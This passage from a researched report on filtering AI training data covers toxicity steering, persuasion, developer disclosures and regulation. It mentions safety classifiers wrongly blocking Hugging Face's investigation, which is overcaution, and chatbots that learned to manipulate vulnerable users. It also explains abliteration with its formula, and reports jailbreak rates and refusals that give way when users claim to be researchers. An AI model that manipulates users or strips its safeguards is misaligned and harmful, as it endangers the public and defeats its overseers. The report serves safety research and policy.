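| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic to begin with, but less toxic after any of these methods. Li and colleagues explain this by how a model represents concepts. It has more concepts than internal dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, scaled to length 1, they define its entanglement as its greatest overlap with any other concept:

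$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

If a model's internal direction for toxicity overlaps with its direction for slang, steering the model away from toxicity also disturbs its slang. In a tiny artificial model, a rare pattern overlapped less with others as the researchers added examples of it. They found only indirect evidence of this effect in larger models. Simple classifiers could detect toxicity from a model's internal activity about one percentage point more accurately when the model had been trained on 4chan data.

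Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's ability to predict ordinary text about twice as much as it damaged the other model's, although weak steering did little harm to either. With strong steering, jailbreaks succeeded on 38.5 per cent of 200 prompts for the 4chan model and 46 per cent for the other, a difference of 15 prompts that could be due to chance. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also switch the steering off, and without steering the 4chan model is the more toxic of the two.

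In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Pratyush Maini and colleagues filtered the training data, rewrote harmful web pages in a safer form, added examples of refusals, and marked harmful text with a special tag. Together, these measures lowered the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that the study's filtered models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than its unfiltered ones, even though both had gone through safety training. In their own tests of these models, filtering didn't consistently increase resistance to fine-tuning.

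Pretraining text about AI can change a model's propensity to behave harmfully. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and gave them scenarios in which an AI has to choose between a safe action and a harmful one. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well lowered the share of harmful choices from 45 to 9 per cent. Filtering out existing writing about AI helped much less, which suggests that adding good examples may work better than removing bad ones. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. However, choosing an answer to a scenario is very different from manipulating a person over a long conversation.

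### Does it matter whether the target is a fact?

Maini et al. and Li et al. both suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien, Casper et al. suspect that this is true only of propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests, and that filtering still works for precise facts found in few documents.

Most of the evidence suggests that filtering limits a model's knowledge more reliably than its propensities. Filters greatly reduced what models knew about biology and medicine, while toxicity filters had mixed results. Toxicity filters did make models write less toxic text before any post-training, so filtering affects propensities to some extent. Their clearest failures were in how well models resisted attacks or responded to later safety training.

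Rathi and Radford found that removing tokens from the training data made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions. This seems to contradict the idea that a model must understand what it is meant to avoid. But the result probably depended on medical words being unfamiliar to the model, and a request to make a lonely widower feel guilty contains no unfamiliar words.

The hypothesis also combines how precise the target is with how few documents contain it, though the two can vary independently. It is a precise fact that Paris is the capital of France, but no filter could remove every page that implies it. A backdoor is a propensity, but a few planted documents can create one, and a developer who found and deleted them all would prevent it. How widely the text is spread may therefore matter more than whether it teaches a fact or a propensity. Researchers could test this by inventing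 a fact and a habit, adding equal numbers of examples of each to a corpus, and removing the same share of both.

Persuasion would be hard to filter on either account, because it is a skill that requires no particular fact and examples of it are everywhere. Some kinds of manipulation are concentrated in fewer documents. Scripts for telephone fraud, for example, contain details about how banks verify their customers, and a filter might catch most of these scripts. The model would then know less about how fraudsters impersonate a bank, but it would still know how to sound reassuring, and a fraudster could supply the missing details in the prompt.

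A model that can manipulate people won't necessarily try to, and post-training may affect whether it tries more than the corpus does. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users. Some of the chatbots learned to manipulate vulnerable users and behave normally with the rest, even when only 2 per cent were vulnerable. They learned this from the reward for approval, without any new text about manipulation.

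### Systems that know nothing about people

A more radical approach would be to keep information about people out of the training data altogether. In "Thoughts on Human Models" (2019), the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant encouraged more work on advanced AI that doesn't model people, partly because models of people make a system harder to check. If a system chooses its answers by predicting what people will approve of, their approval is weak evidence that an answer is good. When engineers inspect a circuit designed by a system, their approval is stronger evidence if the system had no model of them. A system with no model of people would also have difficulty manipulating them.

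Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, described a version of this idea in 2020 in "An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI". He called it STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a system only on technical problems and use tools to examine its internal activity and check that it wasn't modeling anything else.

Narrow systems of this kind already exist, such as protein language models, which are useful to biologists and can't persuade anyone. It is much less clear whether the approach would work for a general scientific assistant. Olmo 3's academic PDFs, code, mathematical pages and preprints come to about 1.4 trillion tokens, or 24 per cent of its pretraining mix, so there is enough technical text to train a fairly large model. But this text is also about people. The PDFs may include papers on marketing and psychology,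 authors argue with their critics, and programmers explain their choices to colleagues in comments. Training only on formal proofs and simulated designs would avoid most of this, but the model couldn't take instructions in ordinary English.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that even a purely technical problem reveals something about whoever set it. For example, a request for a faster circuit that uses less power suggests that its users are impatient and pay for electricity. Bostrom similarly pointed out that a database of peptide chemistry contains clues about the society that produced it. Today's models would probably learn little about manipulation from such clues.

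A corpus of technical text might not be the best way to teach a model science. When Longpre and colleagues removed academic sources from the Pile, scores on academic questions rose by 2.2 per cent. Removing general web pages lowered those scores by 5.9 per cent. The models were small, and the comparison is uneven because the web pages made up about twice as much of the corpus. But the results suggest that general writing contains a good deal of science and helps a model use it.

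Ignorance of people could also be dangerous. A system that designs a dam without knowing that people live downstream can't take their safety into account unless someone writes every relevant requirement into the problem. Hubinger accepted that such a system would be of little use for work that depends on understanding people. Such work includes many of the jobs for which companies now sell language models.

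### An experiment that could settle the matter

None of the filtering experiments described so far removed persuasion from a corpus. A direct test could use the same size of model as O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters, and the same 550 billion tokens of training text. It would need four versions of the corpus:

- the unfiltered text;
- a version without text about persuasion, such as guides to selling, negotiation and propaganda;
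- a version that also lacks text in which people persuade or deceive each other, including advertisements, opinion columns and much fiction;
- a control version that loses as much text as the third, chosen at random from the same kinds of source.

The control matters because the third version would lose so much text that the model might be worse at everything. All four models would then get the same post-training, with no persuasive conversations among the examples.

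Each model would talk to people about political issues, replying at the speed and length a person would. In half of the conversations, the prompt would include a sheet of relevant facts. If the third model did worse than the control only when it didn't have the sheet, it would mainly lack facts. If it did worse even with the sheet, it would probably lack some skill in using facts.

Models this small would not be very persuasive to begin with. Llama 3.1 8B, which shifted opinions by about 6 points, had about 33 times as much pretraining computation. By the trend for scale, the unfiltered model would manage only about

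$$6 - 1.83 \times \log_{10} 33 \approx 3.2 \text{ points}$$

The experiment should therefore be able to detect a loss of one point, or about a third of the effect. Suppose that ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20 points after allowing for people's initial opinions, which is roughly what the margins of error in the debating study imply. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each model would need

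$$n \approx \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 20^2}{1^2} \approx 6{,}300$$

conversations. Testing all four would take about 25,000, fewer than the number of people who took part in the 2025 persuasion study. At the £12 an hour that participants received in the debating study, and 20 minutes for each session, this would cost about £100,000. Training the four models would cost roughly $120,000 at $2 per processor-hour. Comparing the two halves of the experiment, with and without the fact sheet, would need more conversations.

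The researchers should also fine-tune the filtered models on persuasive conversations and test them again. If a few thousand conversations restored the models' ability to persuade, filtering would offer little protection for an open-weight model. Another test should check whether the models can still recognise manipulation in a transcript, since a filter that left a model just as persuasive but easier to fool would do more harm than good.

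## What do developers filter out, and what do rules ask of them?

Commercial developers report removing subjects narrower than persuasion from their training data, such as weapons knowledge, pornography, personal information and child sexual abuse material. Few publish how much they removed or whether the removal changed what their models know. The law mostly requires developers to describe their training data rather than filter it.

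### What developers disclose

When OpenAI released the weights of two models in August 2025, it reported in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity, out of their pretraining data. It reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material from GPT-4o, an earlier hosted model. It did not publish how the filters defined harmful content, how accurate they were or how much they removed.

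Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI also cut several of gpt-oss's biology-related datasets roughly in half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model that performs about as well on general tests and whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict. They concluded that the filtering had not been an easy way to limit the model's biology ability.

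This is weak evidence against filtering, because halving the text on a subject should make little difference. By the rough line for BLOOM, it would lower accuracy on a fact by only

$$10\% \times \log_{10} 2 \approx 3 \text{ percentage points}$$

Removing 99 per cent of the relevant documents would lower it by about 20 points. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the weapons filters, since Wallace and colleagues mention only one difference in training data, the cut in biology text. They suggest the result may even be reassuring, because an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology.

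The table compares this account with those of other developers. The entries for Claude 4, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V2 come from their developers' reports, published in 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Subject removed | Method | Amount | Published effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-oss | Weapons knowledge, mainly biological | Filters from GPT-4o, plus less biology data | About half of several datasets, otherwise undisclosed | None visible from the halving |
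| OpenAI GPT-5 | Personal information, harmful or sensitive content | Classifiers | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Google Gemma 4 | Possibly pornographic, violent or illegal content | "Safety filtering", without details | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic Claude 4 | Unspecified | Deduplication and classification | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Meta Llama 3 | Unsafe content, adult sites, personal information | Filters on websites | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
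| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | Computer security | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | From 90.5 to 81.0 per cent on its own hacking test |
| DeepSeek-V2 | "Contentious" content tied to regional values | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Slightly worse on some moral questions |

Google says it filtered the training data for its open-weight Gemma 4 models but doesn't confirm which subjects it removed. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists safety and quality filtering among its methods, but says only that the process "may also involve" filtering out pornography, violence and child-abuse material. It doesn't mention weapons. The model card for the earlier Gemma 3 is more definite about child-abuse material, describing rigorous filtering at several stages.

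Anthropic measured the effect of a weapons filter on small test models in a 2025 study, but has not published a similar comparison for Claude. OpenAI's descriptions of its hosted models are also general. It wrote in its GPT-5 system card that "rigorous filtering" maintains quality and reduces risk, and used almost the same words for GPT-5.6.

*GPAI Training Transparency*, by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, grades developers' summaries of their training data from A+ to F. The summaries for two of Meta's newest models, Muse Spark and the open-weight Muse Glimmer, each get a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Summaries for several recent Claude models get the same grades, and DeepSeek-V4's gets a D+ for both. The lab lists no summary from Moonshot or Alibaba, but it does not count their models among those required to have one.

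### Why released weights are a different case

A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse and respond. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic found in 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The company banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. A developer can do none of this for a copy of a model running on someone else's computer.

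In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic gave this as a reason open-weight models may be riskier, adding that nobody can withdraw weights after their release. But it opposed a ban and instead asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. It also named its research with AE Studio on removable modules as a promising way to make open models safer. Testing and filtering complement each other because a developer whose open-weight model fails a test needs a remedy that lasts after release.

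The same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter defending open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on closed models misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. An open-weight model with no knowledge of hacking might not have helped either.

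Refusals offer hardly any protection once the weights are public. In a process called abliteration, a program compares a model's internal activity on requests that it refuses and requests that it answers. The difference gives a direction associated with refusal. If $r$ is this direction, scaled to length 1, and $a$ is the model's activity at some point in the network, the program alters the model so that the activity becomes

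$$a' = a - (r \cdot a)\, r$$

The model can then no longer represent the signal that led it to refuse, but it keeps nearly everything else. In *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a *Financial Times* investigation reprinted in The Irish Times, reporters did this to Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without special hardware. The tool's creator claimed that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times.

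Abliteration removes a model's refusals but adds no knowledge, so filtering protects against it where refusal training can't. An attacker can still fine-tune the model on the missing text or put that text in a prompt.

### The call to filter terrorist material

In October 2026, the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism published a test of 134 models using 627 requests that someone planning an attack might make. The National reports that 81 models gave at least one complete answer and another 51 gave useful advice. Only two passed, both made by Anthropic, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*.

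Models gave usable answers to just under 2 per cent of requests when the user claimed to be a terrorist, and to 16.9 per cent when the user claimed to be a safety researcher. This suggests that many refusals depended more on how users described themselves than on what information they requested.

CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that open and closed models scored similarly for safety before alteration. All 13 abliterated models, which had been altered to remove their refusals, failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 for safety in its original form and about 3 after abliteration. The same model had scored 72 per cent on the original WMDP biology test, so it already had a good deal of the knowledge it was refusing to provide.

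After a pilot in July, Tech Against Terrorism asked developers to test for terrorist misuse before release and to extend their refusal training. Its October recommendations included filtering hazardous knowledge and known terrorist content out of training data. It also wanted developers to measure how hard it is to strip each model's safeguards, publish the result and withhold any model that fails a shared test.

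Known terrorist content is one of the easier targets for a filter. Once investigators have identified a manual, a developer can search for copies and near-copies with the same methods used to remove duplicate web pages. But much of the other help a terrorist might want can also be found outside such documents. In one test, the abliterated Llama model gave 18 points of advice on attacking people with a vehicle. A model could assemble much of that kind of answer from news reports and general knowledge of traffic and crowds. Answering the study's questions about radicalising people requires social skills, which are spread even more widely.

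The benchmark would also be a poor test of whether filtering had worked. According to CBS News, it records only whether a model supplies the requested answer, not whether anyone could use it. A filtered model might therefore fail for confidently inventing a useless procedure, similar to the fluent but absurd medical advice that Rathi and Radford's models gave. In the *Financial Times* investigation, Kawin Ethayarajh, a researcher at the University of Chicago, raised the concern that removing dangerous material could leave models too "naive" to notice when someone is using them maliciously.

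### Duties to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, for which the European Commission provides a template. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes that the duty covers both open-source and closed models, and that developers who keep training a model after release must update the summary at least every six months. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

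Developers use the template to report the types of data, the main sources and, in general terms, how they removed illegal content. They report the amount of text only in broad bands, the highest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens". Virology papers are legal, so a developer can complete the template without mentioning whether it removed them. The template has an optional field for other information about data processing, which Google left blank for Gemma 4.

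Compliance has been slow. Blankvoort and Pandit (2026) found that, more than six months after the template appeared, no major provider had published a summary. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticizes vague wording and points out that xAI's section on illegal content doesn't mention child-abuse material. By early December the lab had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models without one, including gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released three days after the duty began. The lab also reports that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

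A well-completed form may still reveal little about filtering. AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* (2026) gives Google's section on data processing 90 per cent for transparency, although it does not specify which harmful content Google removed. The section on public datasets scored 7 per cent.

California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a summary of their datasets, including whether and why they cleaned or modified the data. In principle, this covers a weapons filter more directly than the EU template does. But Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* argues that Anthropic's disclosure names little more than the internet and data the company buys. A reader can't tell from the disclosure whether Claude was trained on virology.

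US federal policy has focused on testing finished models. Homeland Security Newswire's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a June 2026 executive order directing agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and a classified process for measuring their hacking ability.

### Duties to remove

The firmest duties to leave material out of training data concern child-abuse images and copyright rather than dangerous knowledge. Possessing child-abuse images is a crime in the United States and across the EU, whether or not someone trains a model on them. The EU's AI Act requires developers to have a policy for respecting copyright, including requests from rights holders not to mine their work.

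The EU comes closest to requiring a weapons filter in its rules for models with "systemic risk". Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the AI Office has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but developers that don't sign must still meet the law's requirements by other means.

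The code lists filtering training data as one example of a safety measure, alongside monitoring a model's inputs and outputs and training it to refuse. Signatories can choose their measures, but these must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning and suit the way they release the model. A developer of a dangerous open-weight model would struggle to meet that standard with refusal training alone, so the code gives it a strong reason to filter but does not require it to. The code also covers harmful manipulation, for which filtering looks much less promising.

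Many open-weight models may fall outside these rules. The law presumes systemic risk when training takes more than $10^{25}$ operations. OpenAI trained the larger gpt-oss model for 2.1 million processor-hours. Even if every processor had run at its full speed of about $10^{15}$ operations a second in the usual 16-bit arithmetic, the total would be

$$2.1 \times 10^6 \times 3{,}600 \times 10^{15} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{24}$$

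This is below the threshold, although the European Commission can also designate smaller models.

China regulates the content of training data more directly. Its 2023 measures on generative AI, which apply to services offered to the public in China, require providers to use lawful sources and take steps to make training data more accurate and objective. Under TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, developers must reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or harmful. They must then manually check at least 4,000 random items from the whole corpus, and at least 96 per cent must pass. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but companies follow it when they register their services with the authorities.

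The 2024 document's list of harmful content ranges from inciting subversion and promoting terrorism to discrimination, but it doesn't include ordinary virology. A pass rate of 96 per cent would also be far too low to keep a subject out, because the other 4 per cent of a 15-trillion-token corpus could amount to 600 billion tokens.

### Who decides what a model may know?

Filtering gives developers, or the governments that instruct them, some power over what people can learn from a model. A Plebe's Site, a personal blog, raised this objection after Judd Rosenblatt, the head of AE Studio, proposed stripping dangerous capabilities from American open-weight models. The blogger asked "who gets to define what is a dangerous capability?" and worried that the list could grow to include arguments about global warming or criticism of the government.

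Rosenblatt's own examples give some grounds for this worry. He wrote that his company's method could remove knowledge about antisemitism, as well as about weapons and hacking. A model without knowledge about antisemitism would be less able to spread hatred, but also less able to teach the history of the Holocaust or recognise a coded slur. DeepSeek's removal of "contentious" content shows that developers already filter for values as well as danger. China's list shows that a state can classify political speech as harmful.

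Supporters of filtering can reply that developers already decide what models learn whenever they choose sources or rank pages by quality, and that they can at least publish the scope of a safety filter, which would let outsiders check whether they kept to it. For example, C4's builders made its blocklist and filtering method public, which allowed Dodge and colleagues to show that the blocklist removed harmless pages about gay and lesbian people.

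Checking a filter's scope is also much easier than checking that it caught everything. If auditors read 10,000 random documents that a weapons filter removed and find none about politics, they can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 0.03 per cent of the removed documents are about politics. A public list of dangerous terms might help attackers, so a developer could publish the filter's intended scope and show the removed documents only to vetted auditors. Current disclosure rules don't require this, and auditors can't tell from the removed documents whether the intended scope was right.

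The blogger also objects that filtering would limit only American models, since people could get the same knowledge elsewhere. OpenAI's results for gpt-oss partly support this. On most of its biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. If one company filters out a subject and its competitors don't, people can download a competitor's model instead.
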